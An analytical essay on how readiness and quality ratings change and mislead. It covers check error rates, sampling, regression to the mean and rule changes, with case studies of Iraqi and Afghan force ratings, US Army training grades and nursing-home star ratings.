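So far we have assumed that the outsiders are right. Suppose instead that their check passes 90 per cent of the units that belong in tier 1 and 10 per cent of those that don't. Suppose also that 18 of the 38 units that claim tier 1 belong there, as do 2 of the other 62.

| Units | Truly tier 1 | Expected to pass | Share of passes that are truly tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
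| 38 that claimed tier 1 | 18 | 16.2 + 2.0 = 18.2 | 89 per cent |
| 62 that did not | 2 | 1.8 + 6.0 = 7.8 | 23 per cent |
| All 100 | 20 | 26.0 | 69 per cent |

About 18 of the units that claimed tier 1 pass the check, which is almost exactly the number that deserve the tier. But about 2 of those 18 don't deserve it, and about 2 units that do deserve it fail. A headquarters could use the total with some confidence but should be careful about punishing a commander over a single failed check.

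The same check works badly on the other 62 units. Nearly all of them belong in a lower tier, so even a 10 per cent error rate produces about 6 false passes and about 2 true ones. Inspectors who want to promote under-rated units should test each candidate again first.

There is a correction for the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade other models' answers, but Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical tests:

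true share = (share that passed − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

For all 100 units, this gives (0.26 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is correct. The calculation can't show which 20 units make up that share.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Lee and colleagues estimate these rates from a set of answers that people have also graded. An army has no comparable set for its battalions, so it would have to guess the rates or estimate them from units whose ability has become clear in some other way.

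A weak check magnifies errors in the pass rate. If inspectors pass 60 per cent of good units and 40 per cent of the rest, the correction divides by the difference, 0.20, so an error of 3 percentage points in the pass rate becomes one of 15 points in the corrected figure. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction can also mislead when the checker's error rates differ between the groups being compared. In one comparison of two AI models, using the same error rates for both made the worse model look better, with apparently high confidence. An inspectorate that knows much more about tanks than about supply units could make the same mistake if it used one set of error rates for both.

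### Choosing which units to visit

Most inspectorates can visit only a fraction of the units. Suppose this one can make 20 visits and never misjudges a unit. If it chooses the 20 at random from all 100 units, it should find about 7 over-rated ones, since 34 per cent of the units are over-rated. If it chooses them at random from the 38 that claimed tier 1, it should find about 10 or 11, since 20 of those 38 are over-rated.

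Targeted visits therefore find more false ratings for the same money. They also make a check more likely for the units that gain most from exaggerating. But the share of over-rated units they find, 53 per cent, is not typical of the whole force.

A random sample avoids that bias, though 20 visits give only a rough answer. The share of over-rated units in such a sample would usually be between 15 and 53 per cent. An inspectorate that needs both deterrence and an unbiased estimate should probably reserve some visits for random selection and report their results separately. It could also visit half of the tier 1 claimants and a tenth of the others, provided it counts each visited tier 1 claimant as 2 units and each of the other visited units as 10.

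### Re-inspecting the failures

Inspectors often return to the units that failed. Some of these will pass the second time even if they haven't changed, because bad luck contributed to the first result and is unlikely to recur. This is called regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that it occurs whenever two paired measurements are imperfectly correlated, as with a student's midterm and final exam marks.

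With the imperfect check described above, about 20 of the 38 units that claimed tier 1 fail. Roughly 2 of these belong in tier 1 but were unlucky, and 18 belong in a lower tier. If the inspectors repeat the check a month later and no unit has changed, about 90 per cent of the unlucky units and 10 per cent of the others will pass, or between 3 and 4 units in total. If headquarters had sent all 20 on a remedial course in the meantime, it might credit the course with these passes even though the course had no effect.

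The inspectors would see the reverse if they also returned to the 18 units that had passed. Between 3 and 4 of those would now fail, and the total number of passes would stay the same. (This assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are different each time. If they failed a unit because they misunderstood its job, they will probably fail it again.)

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that, without a comparison group, regression to the mean is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme. The headquarters could send a random 10 of the 20 failed units on the course first and re-inspect all 20 before sending the rest. With groups this small, though, a difference of 5 passes to 2 could easily be luck. It might also be hard to justify delaying the course for a unit that is about to deploy. Re-inspecting a few of the units that passed is easier to arrange,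 and gives the headquarters some idea of how often results change when nobody has done anything.

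## Revising a tier and explaining the change

A unit can fail an inspection and pass it a month later without having improved. The number of top-tier units can likewise change even if the units haven't, so whoever explains a new number should find out how much of the change came from the units before praising or blaming anyone for it.

### Five possible causes

A count can change for five reasons, and several may apply at once.

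| What may have changed | How to find out |
|---|---|
| The units counted | Compare the lists of units from both dates |
| The cut-off or definition | Compare both versions of the scale, then apply the new one to the old data |
| The raters or their instructions | Ask who rated each unit and what guidance they had, or have both sets of raters grade the same units |
| The evidence | Ask which figures came from the unit and which from somebody else |
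| The capability | Compare the same units under the same rules, with the same kind of evidence |

The table is easiest to work down in this order. Comparing two lists of units takes a few minutes, but an official can see a change in capability only after allowing for everything else. An official who starts with capability will probably find something that seems to explain the change in tier, because any large force has commanders who have just left and shipments of parts that are late.

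People easily confuse a new cut-off with new evidence. Suppose a unit reports that 82 per cent of its vehicles work, and the top tier starts at 80. If headquarters raises the cut-off to 85, the unit loses the tier even though nobody disputes its figure. The unit also loses the tier if the cut-off stays at 80 but an inspector finds that only 78 per cent of the vehicles work. It needs to repair more vehicles in both cases, but it needs to explain why it reported 82 per cent only in the second.

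Most of these causes can raise or lower a count. A looser definition raises it, for example, and coalition commanders in Afghanistan later redefined the top tier for Afghan units. A round of visits to top-tier units alone is one exception, because it can't raise the number in that tier.

The lists of units are also useful because a net change can hide a lot of movement. A fall from 50 to 48 top-tier units may mean that 2 dropped out, or that 12 dropped out and 10 others moved up. A headquarters would worry much more about the second case, since its planners can't rely on a top-tier unit staying in that tier.

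### A fall from 50 to 34

Here is an invented example. An army had 50 top-tier units last year and has 34 this year, which looks like the loss of about a third of its best units. The army rated the same units both times, with the same raters. But it raised the cut-off for working vehicles from 80 to 85 per cent, and it replaced the units' own vehicle counts with counts by inspectors. To separate the causes, an analyst changes one thing at a time:

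| Year of the data | Cut-off | Who counted the vehicles | Top-tier units | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 80 | The units | 50 | |
| Last year | 85 | The units | 40 | −10 |
| Last year | 85 | Inspectors | 31 | −9 |
| This year | 85 | Inspectors | 34 | +3 |

The changes add up to the reported fall:

−10 − 9 + 3 = −16

The new cut-off and the new evidence removed 19 units from last year's count. Judged by the same rules in both years, the army gained 3 top-tier units. A minister who saw only the fall from 50 to 34 might dismiss the general even though the force had improved slightly.

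The number of failures attributed to the new cut-off, and the number attributed to the new evidence, depend on which change the analyst applies first. If a unit reported 82 per cent and inspectors found 78, it fails under either change alone, so its failure is attributed to whichever change is applied first. If a unit reported 87 per cent and inspectors found 83, it fails only when both changes apply, so its failure is attributed to whichever is applied last.

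Suppose that 12 of the original 50 units would have failed if inspectors had counted the vehicles and the cut-off had stayed at 80. Changing the evidence first then gives a different split:

| Order | Due to the cut-off | Due to the evidence | Due to the units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off first | −10 | −9 | +3 | −16 |
| Evidence first | −7 | −12 | +3 | −16 |

Both rows are valid, so an analyst can report both or average them, which gives 8.5 units for the cut-off and 10.5 for the evidence. An analyst shouldn't try every order and then publish the one that most favours the inspectors or the units.

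The improvement of 3 also depends on a choice, because the analyst measured it under the new rules. If the units still report their own vehicle counts, the analyst can also score this year's reports at the old cut-off. Suppose that gives 48 top-tier units, a fall of 2. The units may have got slightly worse by the old standard and slightly better by the new one. Or they may have started to report more honestly once inspectors began to visit, which is one explanation for the fall in countries' health scores between 2016 and 2017. Either way, errors in the inspectors' counts could have produced a gain as small as 3.

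The calculation also needs inspectors' counts from last year, which an army that started inspections this year won't have. It could look for old records that somebody else kept, such as repair invoices. Otherwise it can measure the gap between units' counts and inspectors' counts this year and apply that gap to last year's reports. This assumes that units exaggerated by the same amount in both years, which is doubtful if they knew this year that inspectors were coming.

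### Why the Iraqi count fell from three to one

The same questions arose in Iraq about a much smaller number. Lieutenant General David Petraeus, who had just spent 15 months in charge of training the Iraqi forces, described the scale in the *Defense Department Special Briefing* (2005).

| Level | Meaning | Battalions in early October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fully independent, needing nothing from the coalition | 1 |
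| 2 | Able to take the lead, with coalition support | About 35 |
| 3 | Fighting alongside coalition forces | About 80 |
| 4 | Still forming and training | Not given |

Level 1 was an extremely demanding standard. Petraeus gave the example of a police unit, similar in purpose to the FBI's hostage rescue team, that planned raids from Iraqi intelligence and carried them out alone. The coalition mainly helped the unit get through the checkpoint of the base where it lived. The unit was still at level 2 because it relied on others for supplies.

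The ratings covered personnel, command and control, training, supply, equipment and leadership. By 2006, according to GAO, the chief of the coalition's adviser team and the Iraqi commander jointly prepared the ratings each month. They gave each area a colour, from green for level 1 to red for level 4, and considered the colours when they chose an overall level. The instructions GAO describes don't tie the overall level to the lowest-rated area, so two pairs of raters could reasonably have chosen different levels from the same colours.

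U.S. senators learned on 29 September 2005 that the count had fallen from the three battalions reported in June to one. In *Senate Hearing 109-386*, Casey's first explanation was that things had changed in the battalions, and he mentioned personnel, leadership and training. He later said that a battalion takes a couple of steps backwards when its commander is dismissed.

All of these are changes in capability. The Sun Journal (2005) reported that Casey added during a break in the hearing that the personnel changes had happened "some time ago" and that he didn't have all the details.

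The next day he gave a different account. He still didn't know the specific reasons for the drop, but he recalled that the command had adjusted the rating system after its first run in the spring to make it easier to understand, and had clarified the instructions for the American and Iraqi officers who did the rating. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Rumsfeld dismisses report on Iraqi troop readiness* also reports him saying that the original three units were one brigade and two battalions, and that the one battalion now at level 1 was not among them.

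If the remaining battalion was new to the top tier, all three of the original units had left it, so the net fall of two was three units down and one up in about four months. Either Iraqi units were gaining and losing full independence very quickly, or the ratings were unstable. Unstable ratings seem more likely, because the standard depended heavily on supply systems, which take years to build.

The original group also included a brigade, which contains several battalions, so "three battalions" was never an accurate description. If the command counted brigades in the spring but only battalions in the autumn, one of the three units would have dropped out of the count without any change in its rating. It is unclear from Casey's remarks whether this happened.

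Petraeus gave some direct evidence that the raters had changed their minds. He said that in one case a higher commander asked an adviser whether a unit was really at level 1, and the adviser answered that maybe it wasn't and to put it at level 2. The story mentions no change in the unit, and it doesn't show which rating was right, since the adviser may have corrected a mistake or given way to a superior. Petraeus described the system as very young and said its users had no equivalent of the US Army's long regulation on how to fill in the form.

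He also mentioned a battalion on Haifa Street in Baghdad that raters had "just reassessed as part of the process", moving it from level 1 to level 2. That sounds more like a revised judgement than a decline, particularly as he was citing the battalion as a success.

Better evidence may have contributed too. The coalition had begun placing advisers with Iraqi units that spring, and Casey told the senators that the teams let the command see the units "warts and all". An adviser who has lived with a battalion for five months will know about weaknesses that everyone missed in the first few weeks.

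There is some evidence for each of the five causes, though the units counted are only a possible cause. At least part of the fall probably came from the rating system, but the public record isn't good enough to say how much. This is a poor result, because the command had only three units to explain and an officer with the May and September forms could have written a paragraph about each.

### How senators and generals read the fall

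Senators read the fall as a loss of capability. McCain asked Casey to confirm that the number had gone from three to one, and later questioned whether the Iraqis could take over the fighting. Senator Susan Collins said it didn't feel like progress and asked whether the United States had lost ground in training the Iraqis. Their reading was reasonable, because the two figures had the same label and nobody had yet told the senators that the method had changed in between.

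Casey told Collins that the command had "absolutely not" lost ground. He argued that it had deliberately set a very high standard for level 1, which the Iraqis would not reach for some time, and was concentrating on level 2. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, doubted that independence was the right measure for every kind of unit, noting that America's NATO allies and South Korea also depended on American help.

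At a press conference the next day, Rumsfeld said people were "chasing the wrong rabbit". The Lawrence Journal-World reports that he called the decline irrelevant, then took that back a few minutes later and said its relevance was minimal. Casey said it didn't matter to him for now whether one unit or three could operate alone, but that it would in a year, according to DefenceTalk's *Rumsfeld, Casey Defend Status of Iraqi Forces* (2005).

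The command had a good argument for focusing on level 2. A battalion at that level could take charge of an area and free American troops to go elsewhere, so the level 2 figure was more useful than the top-tier figure for planning withdrawals. But the argument would have been more convincing in June, when the top-tier figure was higher. If an organisation plays down a measure only after it falls, people have reason to suspect the next measure it recommends.

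The level 2 figures had the same weakness as the level 1 figures. Casey said the number of level 2 units had doubled since May. But when Levin asked him for the May figures at the hearing, he had replied that the system only started in May and that May was "just a trial".

If the adjustments after that trial make the fall at level 1 hard to interpret, they also make the rise at level 2 hard to interpret. Some of the rise could have come from units that dropped out of level 1, but there were too few to account for much of it. The command could have settled the matter by rescoring the May reports under the clarified instructions.

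Counts of operations depended less on the scale. Casey said that the number of company-size or larger operations involving Iraqi forces, alone or with American troops, had risen from about 100 in May to more than 1,300. The increase is strong evidence that the coalition was using Iraqi units much more, but weaker evidence that they had become more capable, because the coalition had adopted a policy of putting Iraqis in the lead as early as possible.

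By February 2006 no battalions remained at level 1, while the number able to lead with American support had risen from 36 to 53. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Now Has No Units Able to Stand Alone* reports that Lieutenant General Gene Renuart didn't know exactly why the last battalion had lost its rating, but cited the general weakness of Iraqi transport and supply. Since that weakness already existed in September, when the battalion was at level 1, it could explain why the September rating had been too high, but not why the battalion would have got worse since then.

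Similar-sounding counts added to the confusion. GAO reports that the number of Iraqi battalions leading operations in their own areas rose from 37 in January 2006 to 85 in August. These figures aren't directly comparable with Renuart's 53, because GAO counted battalions that had been assigned an area and Renuart counted those judged able to lead.

Even the total of trained and equipped forces mixed two definitions, because the police figures included people absent without leave and the army figures did not. That total rose from about 174,000 in July 2005 to 294,000 in August 2006.

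GAO wanted the reports on individual units so that it could judge whether the assessments were useful or needed changes, check that the totals matched the reports behind them, and find shortages in areas such as equipment and leadership. The same reports would have helped to explain the revisions. If a battalion had dropped a level because its supply rating went from green to yellow, an auditor could have checked whether it was short of lorries. If the level had changed but every colour had stayed the same, the auditor could have asked the raters why.

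The command updated its form and instructions again in March 2006. A comparison between 2005 and late 2006 therefore has to allow for at least two revisions of the system, as well as any changes in the units themselves.

### New training grades in the US Army

From about 2016 the US Army made its training ratings more objective. Commanders had been grading each essential task on a three-level scale, largely on their own judgement. The Army introduced five grades, from fully trained to untrained, and tied them to written criteria. These included how many steps of the task the unit performed correctly, how many of its soldiers and leaders took part, and whether people from outside the unit evaluated the result.

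A company could lose its top grade under these rules even if it performs as well as before. Suppose it carried out a night attack very well in 2015 with a third of its soldiers away on courses, and its commander honestly graded the task as trained. The same performance a few years later might fall short because too few soldiers took part or because no one from outside the company observed it. A superior can learn more from the new grade about how much evidence there is, but can't compare it directly with the old one.

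The Army also can't easily rescore past grades. A commander's grade of "trained" doesn't show who was present or who evaluated the exercise, so an analyst would need the original training records. Someone would also have to decide how many points each of the five grades is worth before the old scoring formula would work.

The Pentagon classifies detailed readiness ratings, so outsiders can't count how many units changed level because of the Army's new grades. This slightly complicates GAO's finding that readiness on land rose between fiscal years 2017 and 2019, a period that began soon after the Army introduced those grades. Stricter criteria might have lowered ratings at first, and some of the later rise might then reflect units that had learned to schedule outside evaluations, or the units may have trained more.

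### Nursing-home stars

Two changes to the ratings of American nursing homes are much better documented. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, gives each home an overall rating of one to five stars based on inspections, staffing and quality measures, such as how many residents receive certain drugs. The homes themselves report much of the information behind these measures.

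By early 2015 about 80 per cent of homes had four or five stars for their quality measures. A family choosing between homes learns little from a grade that nearly everyone gets, so CMS raised the cut-offs that February. According to CMS (2015), the effects were large:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with four or five stars for quality measures | About 80% | About 49% |
| Homes with one star for quality measures | 8.5% | 13% |

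CMS expected about two-thirds of homes to lose stars for quality measures and about one-third to lose stars overall. The overall effect was probably smaller because inspections count the most in the overall rating. Littlehale, writing in the trade publication McKnight's, gives a similar figure, with 28 per cent of homes losing one overall star and 3 per cent losing two. Together, that is roughly 5,000 of the nearly 16,000 homes.

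Few if any of those homes can have become worse at looking after people on the day CMS published the new ratings. Besides changing the cut-offs, CMS added two measures of antipsychotic drug use and tightened the rule for staffing. To get four stars for staffing, a home now needed four stars either for registered nurses or for staff as a whole, and at least three for the other (CMS, 2015). A home could have lost a star because of any of these changes, and the national totals don't show which reason was most common.

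McKnight's reported an outcry from homes over stars lost through "purely administrative changes", and one critic complained that each new round would invalidate the previous system. A CMS official said the agency wanted to adjust the thresholds more often. Both sides had a point, because regular increases keep the stars useful for a family choosing a home this month, but prevent anyone from using them to judge whether homes have improved since last year. CMS could serve both purposes by publishing a second score against a fixed standard.

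In April 2018, under a memo to state inspectors (CMS, 2018), CMS began basing its staffing stars on payroll data instead of the staffing levels that homes reported when inspectors came. Doubts about the self-reported figures had led Congress to require payroll data in the 2010 Affordable Care Act, according to NursingHome411 (2018), an advocacy site. The payroll reports cover every quarter, and CMS can audit them. CMS warned that a home that missed the deadline for submitting its data, or whose figures turned out to be badly wrong, would get one star for staffing and lose one overall star for a quarter.

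In July 2018, 1,387 of 15,616 homes, about 9 per cent, received one star for staffing because they had too many days without a registered nurse or lacked usable data. About half of them also lost an overall star. These counts come from KFF Health News's analysis of Medicare data, not from CMS. They don't measure the effect of switching to payroll data, because the first payroll-based stars had already appeared in April. Measuring that effect would require comparing each home's last rating under the old system with its first under the new one.

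By April 2019 the number of downgraded homes had risen by 251 to 1,638, according to KFF Health News' *Short-Staffed Nursing Homes See Drop In Medicare Ratings*. The rise doesn't by itself show that staffing had got worse, because CMS had also tightened the test. The accountancy firm CLA explains in *Nursing Homes' Star Ratings Significantly Impacted by New CMS Updates* that the limit on days without a registered nurse went from seven to four in a quarter. Some of the 1,638 homes would have escaped the downgrade under the old limit. If more than 251 of them would have, the number of homes failing the old test had fallen.

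Payroll data are better evidence than a form filled in for an inspector, but they are not an independent check. The US health department's Office of Inspector General points out that nursing homes still report the data themselves. It also warns that the star ratings use quarterly averages, which can hide days when a home was short of staff. It found that 7 per cent of homes had staffing below one or more required levels on at least 30 days in 2018.

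### Keeping ratings comparable

The simplest precaution is to publish the old and new scores side by side for at least one period. CMS came fairly close to this in 2017 when, according to its records, it started posting payroll hours before they counted towards any stars. Nursing homes could anticipate the change, and researchers could compare the payroll figures with the older ones. If staffing or training varies with the season, publishing both sets for a full year is better than for a single month.

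An organisation should also rescore past data under the new rules, as in the 50-to-34 example, and publish the results for as many years as it can. Where the records don't allow this, it should mark a break in the series so that readers don't infer a trend across it. Ideally, it should introduce multiple rule changes one at a time. CMS couldn't reasonably be expected to release new stars every month, but it could have calculated the effect of each 2015 change separately and published those effects together.

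Counting the movements in and out of each tier takes little work, and the count can be published without naming any units. The American command in Iraq could have reported that "three units left level 1 and one joined it" without revealing to the insurgents which units had moved.

Finally, somebody should keep a dated log of definitions, cut-offs, evidence and instructions. For the invented army, it might read:

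| Date | Change | Last year's top-tier count under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Headquarters raised the cut-off for working vehicles from 80 to 85 per cent | 40, previously 50 |
| 1 June | Inspectors' counts replaced the units' own | 31, previously 40 |

The log should include clarifications, even those that seem minor. In Iraq, Casey could recall only that there had been some, and outsiders could not tell whether they had made level 1 harder to reach. Precise wording also matters. KFF Health News describes the 2019 nursing-home rule as covering homes with no registered nurse for "four days or more", while CLA describes it as covering more than four days. The difference could change the rating of a home with exactly four such days by several stars.

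## Testing tiers against later events

A dated log can show whether this year's tiers are comparable with last year's, but not whether either set was right. Checking that requires looking at how the units performed when they needed the capability. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a rating correlates with later performance. If tier 1 units go on to do better than tier 2 units at the job the scale names, the scale has some predictive validity. If they do no better, the ratings are of little use to a planner, however carefully auditors have checked them.

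### Why the test is rare

Most units never face the event they prepare for. When one does, it may be years after the rating, and by then many of the people the commander rated will have left. The enemy, the equipment and the amount of outside help may also have changed.

Another problem is that commanders don't hand out fights at random. Suppose tier 1 units win 70 per cent of hard fights and 95 per cent of easy ones, while tier 2 units win 50 and 90 per cent. The tier 1 units are better at both. But a sensible general gives them most of the hard fights, say 80 per cent of their total, and gives tier 2 units hard fights only 20 per cent of the time:

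tier 1 wins = 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75 per cent

tier 2 wins = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 per cent

An analyst who compared only the totals would conclude that the lower-rated units were more capable. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to compare units that faced similar fights, and there may not be many.

The rating can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. If a headquarters takes help away from units that reach the top tier, those units will probably do worse than they would have in a lower tier. Something like this happened in Afghanistan, where the United States and its allies were building an army and a police force and rated them from 2005 until shortly before both collapsed.

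### Four rating systems in ten years

The main auditor of these ratings was the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an agency that Congress created in 2008. SIGAR's *Reconstructing the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2017) describes four systems:

| System | Introduced | Highest tier | Level of unit rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability Milestone | July 2005 | CM1 | Army battalions and police districts |
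| Commander's Unit Assessment Tool | April 2010 | Changed several times | Down to army battalions |
| Regional status report | July 2013 | "Fully capable" | Fewer, selected units |
| Monthly assessment report | January 2015 | "Sustainable" | Army corps and police headquarters |

Under the first system, foreign advisers rated the Afghan units they worked with. On 29 March 2010, shortly before that system ended, 34 of 150 army units and 15 of 130 police units were at CM1.

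Under a 2008 definition, a CM1 unit could carry out its main missions but might still need specified help from foreign partners. The Pentagon and the NATO-led coalition created a higher expectation in official statements, saying that such a unit should be capable of "independent operations".

### What SIGAR found in 2010

SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) was the first independent evaluation of the Capability Milestone system, which was then almost five years old. The auditors visited 18 units in the capital, the north and the east. The units included four police districts in Kabul, three precincts in the city of Kunduz, the police districts of Aliabad, Kameh and Bati Kot, and units of the army's 201st and 209th Corps. They didn't visit the south or west, but the auditors studied rating records and hundreds of written assessments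 from elsewhere.

The ratings relied too heavily on counting people and equipment. Such counts made up seventy per cent of the measures on the police checklist. In Bati Kot, a top-rated district, the form counted ten vehicles, but the district had only three capable drivers. A police adviser in Kunduz complained that the form gave a much better rating than the one he was trying to report.

The army's personnel figures included all soldiers assigned to a unit, whether or not they were present. One battalion of the 205th Corps had 795 soldiers assigned to its 796 places, so it got the top rating for personnel, but only 469 were present for duty. SIGAR calculated that the battalion's personnel rating would have been CM3 if the raters had used that figure.

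Raters also worked from different definitions of CM1. One document dated 30 November 2009 allowed a battalion to depend on the coalition only for close air support, medical evacuation, and artillery or similar fire. Another document of the same date set a general standard of more than 85 per cent of capability. A report from the western command six weeks later required the unit to sustain independent operations.

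Some ratings were old. In December 2009, 44 per cent of the expected police assessments were missing, and some earlier ratings stayed in the summaries for up to four months. Other ratings came from advisers who had hardly seen the units. One team in Kabul had taken on an extra army battalion and sometimes telephoned its police districts instead of visiting them.

Some errors may have made the force look worse than it was. Pentagon reports to Congress gave ratings for as many as 559 police units, although advisers were assessing only 229 as of March 2010. The Pentagon had put the unassessed units at CM4, the lowest tier, and nobody knew whether some deserved a higher one.

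The auditors found that CM1 units were generally more capable than CM2 units, and so on down the scale, but that units with the same tier in different regions were not always comparable. The tiers were therefore somewhat useful for judging which of two neighbouring battalions was stronger, but much less useful for counting how many battalions in the country could fight alone.

Lieutenant General William Caldwell, who ran the training of Afghan forces, objected that the audit used six-month-old data and ignored recent progress (Epatko, 2010, *Rating System of Afghan Forces 'Not Reliable'*). SIGAR replied that it had visited the units in February and March 2010 and read records dated up to 29 March. Caldwell may have been right that training was improving, but the rating form still counted absent soldiers, and the coalition had already decided to replace the system.

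### What happened when the advisers left

The audit also contains something close to a test of predictive validity. The auditors followed ratings from February 2009 to January 2010 and counted the units that fell at least one tier:

| Group | Fell at least one tier |
|---|---|
| All army units | 52 of 137 (38%) |
| All police districts | 67 of 101 (66%) |
| Army units that had reached CM1 | 20 of 51 (39%) |
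| Police districts that had reached CM1 | 22 of 31 (71%) |

Eleven of the army units and four of the police districts that dropped from CM1 had regained it by January. A police district's CM1 rating was therefore a poor guide even to its rating within the same year. The figures can't distinguish real decline from a new adviser's different idea of CM1, although heavy losses of trained police certainly contributed to the drops.

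The coalition also gave units a reason to avoid the top rating, CM1. It reduced its support for army units at CM1 and planned to withdraw all advisers from police units with that rating. The advisers brought protection, supplies, money and prestige. A team that checked top-rated army units reported that Afghan soldiers feared CM1 would mean "you're on your own".

By March 2010 only one police district, Baghlan-e Jadid in the north, had completed this process. It reached CM1 in August 2008 and held that rating until June 2009, when it graduated and its advisers left. Nobody directly assessed it after that, but the coalition's March 2010 summary still listed it at CM1. When SIGAR asked to visit, American advisers said the district was not secure. A coalition official said the police force there had "withered away to the point that it barely functions".

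Two other districts had reached the stage just before graduation, then fell back after their original advisers left. Three districts are too few to give a failure rate, and security in Baghlan was getting worse anyway. But removing support from a few top-rated units was the right experiment, because the coalition could see what became of them 11 years before it removed support from every unit.

Waza Zadran, a district in the east, shows how quickly a police unit could lose its officers. The coalition trained 23 of the district's police in April 2008, and a year later the unit had a top rating and was due to graduate. In July 2009 advisers found 6 police there, out of an authorised 53. By February 2010 the unit was rated CM4.

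### "Independent with advisors"

The Commander's Unit Assessment Tool, which replaced the Capability Milestone ratings, asked for descriptions of leadership and morale as well as numbers. That was a real improvement. But the coalition kept changing the names of the tiers:

| Date | Highest tier | Lowest tier for an assessed unit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | Effective with advisors | Ineffective |
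| July 2010 | Independent | Ineffective |
| October 2010 | Independent | Established |
| August 2011 | Independent with advisors | Established |

(SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) says in its text that "independent with advisors" was already the top tier in April 2010, but its own table gives the names above.)

In July 2011, an Afghan battalion that fought well with American advisers beside it would have fallen short of the top tier, "independent". A month later, after the tier was renamed, the same battalion might have qualified without any change in what it could do. John Sopko, then the head of SIGAR, told Congress in *Assessing the Capabilities and Effectiveness of the Afghan National Defense and Security* (2016) that GAO had raised this in 2012, when it attributed part of the increase in top-rated units to the new name.

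SIGAR later argued that the rating systems had become a means of creating "the illusion of progress". But coalition officials told SIGAR that the systems were changed because ratings had been inflated and raters didn't understand the differences between the tiers. The evidence doesn't settle what the officials intended. It is hard to see how replacing "ineffective" with "established" would correct inflated ratings, since it left raters with no plain word for a bad unit.

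"Independent with advisors" is easier to defend, because it describes a battalion that had advisers more accurately than "independent" does. It is an absurd name for a goal, since the goal was a force that needed no advisers. Leaving it at the top of the scale did harm because there was then no tier for a unit that could manage alone, and so no way to report that few or none could.

### The Afghan forces rate themselves

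*Afghan National Security Forces* (February 2014), SIGAR's audit of the newer ratings, found that advisers had applied the tool inconsistently, and warned that as foreign troops left, the US military would have to rely on Afghan forces to rate themselves. The Pentagon had no plan for collecting and validating the ratings during the withdrawal. The military generally accepted SIGAR's recommendations but rejected one for more detailed comments from advisers, saying the comments already explained the causes of problems.

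The warning came true within two years. Coalition forces in Afghanistan had fallen from as many as 130,000 troops to fewer than 13,000. Sopko testified in 2016 that advisers had little or no direct contact with units below the army corps and regional police headquarters, and relied almost entirely on data from the Afghan ministries. He compared this to a fox guarding a hen house. The ministries had a financial interest in the numbers, since American money paid the salaries, including those of soldiers and police who didn't exist.

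The World's *NATO has suddenly classified details Afghan military and police capabilities* (2016) reports that five of 18 regional police components were rated "fully capable" of training in one April, but only two were by July. It suggests that the method might have changed between reports. In October 2014 the coalition decided to classify future assessments, so the public could no longer look for similar changes.

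The monthly report that began in 2015 rated only headquarters. Its top tier, "sustainable", required a headquarters to stay "fully capable" for three months in a row and to need the coalition only for new systems or advanced operations. According to SIGAR, the military said the report was not intended to evaluate the entire force, but no other regular report rated the battalions that would do the fighting.

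### The collapse

By July 2021 American troops were leaving for good. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that month that SIGAR had written in a new paper that it was still hard to project how the Afghan forces would perform without direct American combat support. The Pentagon's press secretary said the forces had many advantages over the Taliban, but declined to share any assessment of how they were doing in battle. By one outside tracker's count, the number of districts the Taliban held had risen from 73 to 204 since the start of May, and in August the Afghan forces collapsed.

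SIGAR gives six immediate causes. The American decision to withdraw comes first, because it destroyed the morale of soldiers who had relied on the United States to prevent heavy losses and make sure their government paid them. The others are reduced American support, the forces' failure to become self-sustaining, President Ashraf Ghani's frequent changes of commanders, the lack of a national security strategy, and the Taliban's skill in exploiting these weaknesses.

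The loss of air power illustrates this. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 and limited them after its 2020 agreement with the Taliban. The Afghan air force was supposed to fill part of the gap, but it was not expected to be self-sufficient before 2030. In May 2021 the United States withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft on site, so fewer of them could fly. Ground units then complained that they were short of ammunition, food and water.

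The same report lists poor assessment among eight deeper causes, along with corruption, badly prepared advisers and unrealistic timetables. The Pentagon disputed some of its conclusions. The Pentagon and the State Department had also denied SIGAR access to their staff, so the report relies heavily on former officials and Afghans, some of whom had reputations to protect. Many of the former officials and others interviewed for SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) doubted that success had ever been possible. If they are right, better ratings might have shown the problem earlier but not helped anyone solve it.

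### Were the ratings wrong?

Some of the ratings were false, although the collapse does not prove that all of them were. Baghlan-e Jadid, for example, was not a CM1 district in March 2010 under any definition then in use, and nobody had checked whether it was.

Other ratings may well have been true. A battalion that could plan and fight its own operations as long as the coalition supplied air support, medical evacuation and artillery met one of the official definitions of CM1 exactly. If it fell apart in 2021 without that support, that did not make the old rating false. The rating described what the battalion could do with coalition help, and people had used it to predict what the battalion would do without that help.

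The military's own official statements had described CM1 as independence, so it would be a weak defence to say that the definitions mentioned coalition support and careless readers missed it. Publishing a second tier that excluded this support would have distinguished what the forces could do with it from what they could do alone.

The collapse also can't show whether higher-rated units did better than lower-rated ones, because nearly the whole force was gone within weeks and outcomes varied little. An analyst could compare ratings with how long each unit held out, but the later ratings were classified and covered only headquarters.

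The earlier ratings are too old for this test. According to SIGAR, the army lost about a third of its members every year. If the losses fell evenly on everyone, only about 4 per cent, or (2/3)⁸, of a battalion's 2013 soldiers would still have been serving in 2021. The true share was likely higher, since losses probably fell more heavily on recruits. Even so, a 2013 rating described a largely different group of people from those serving in 2021.

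Congress commissioned CNA, a research organisation, to study what the Afghan forces would need after 2014 and which gaps would persist. In January 2014, CNA predicted that the Taliban would expand into areas the coalition had left and encircle key cities. The prediction held up rather well. The Taliban took Kunduz in September 2015, and the Afghan forces needed American help to retake it.

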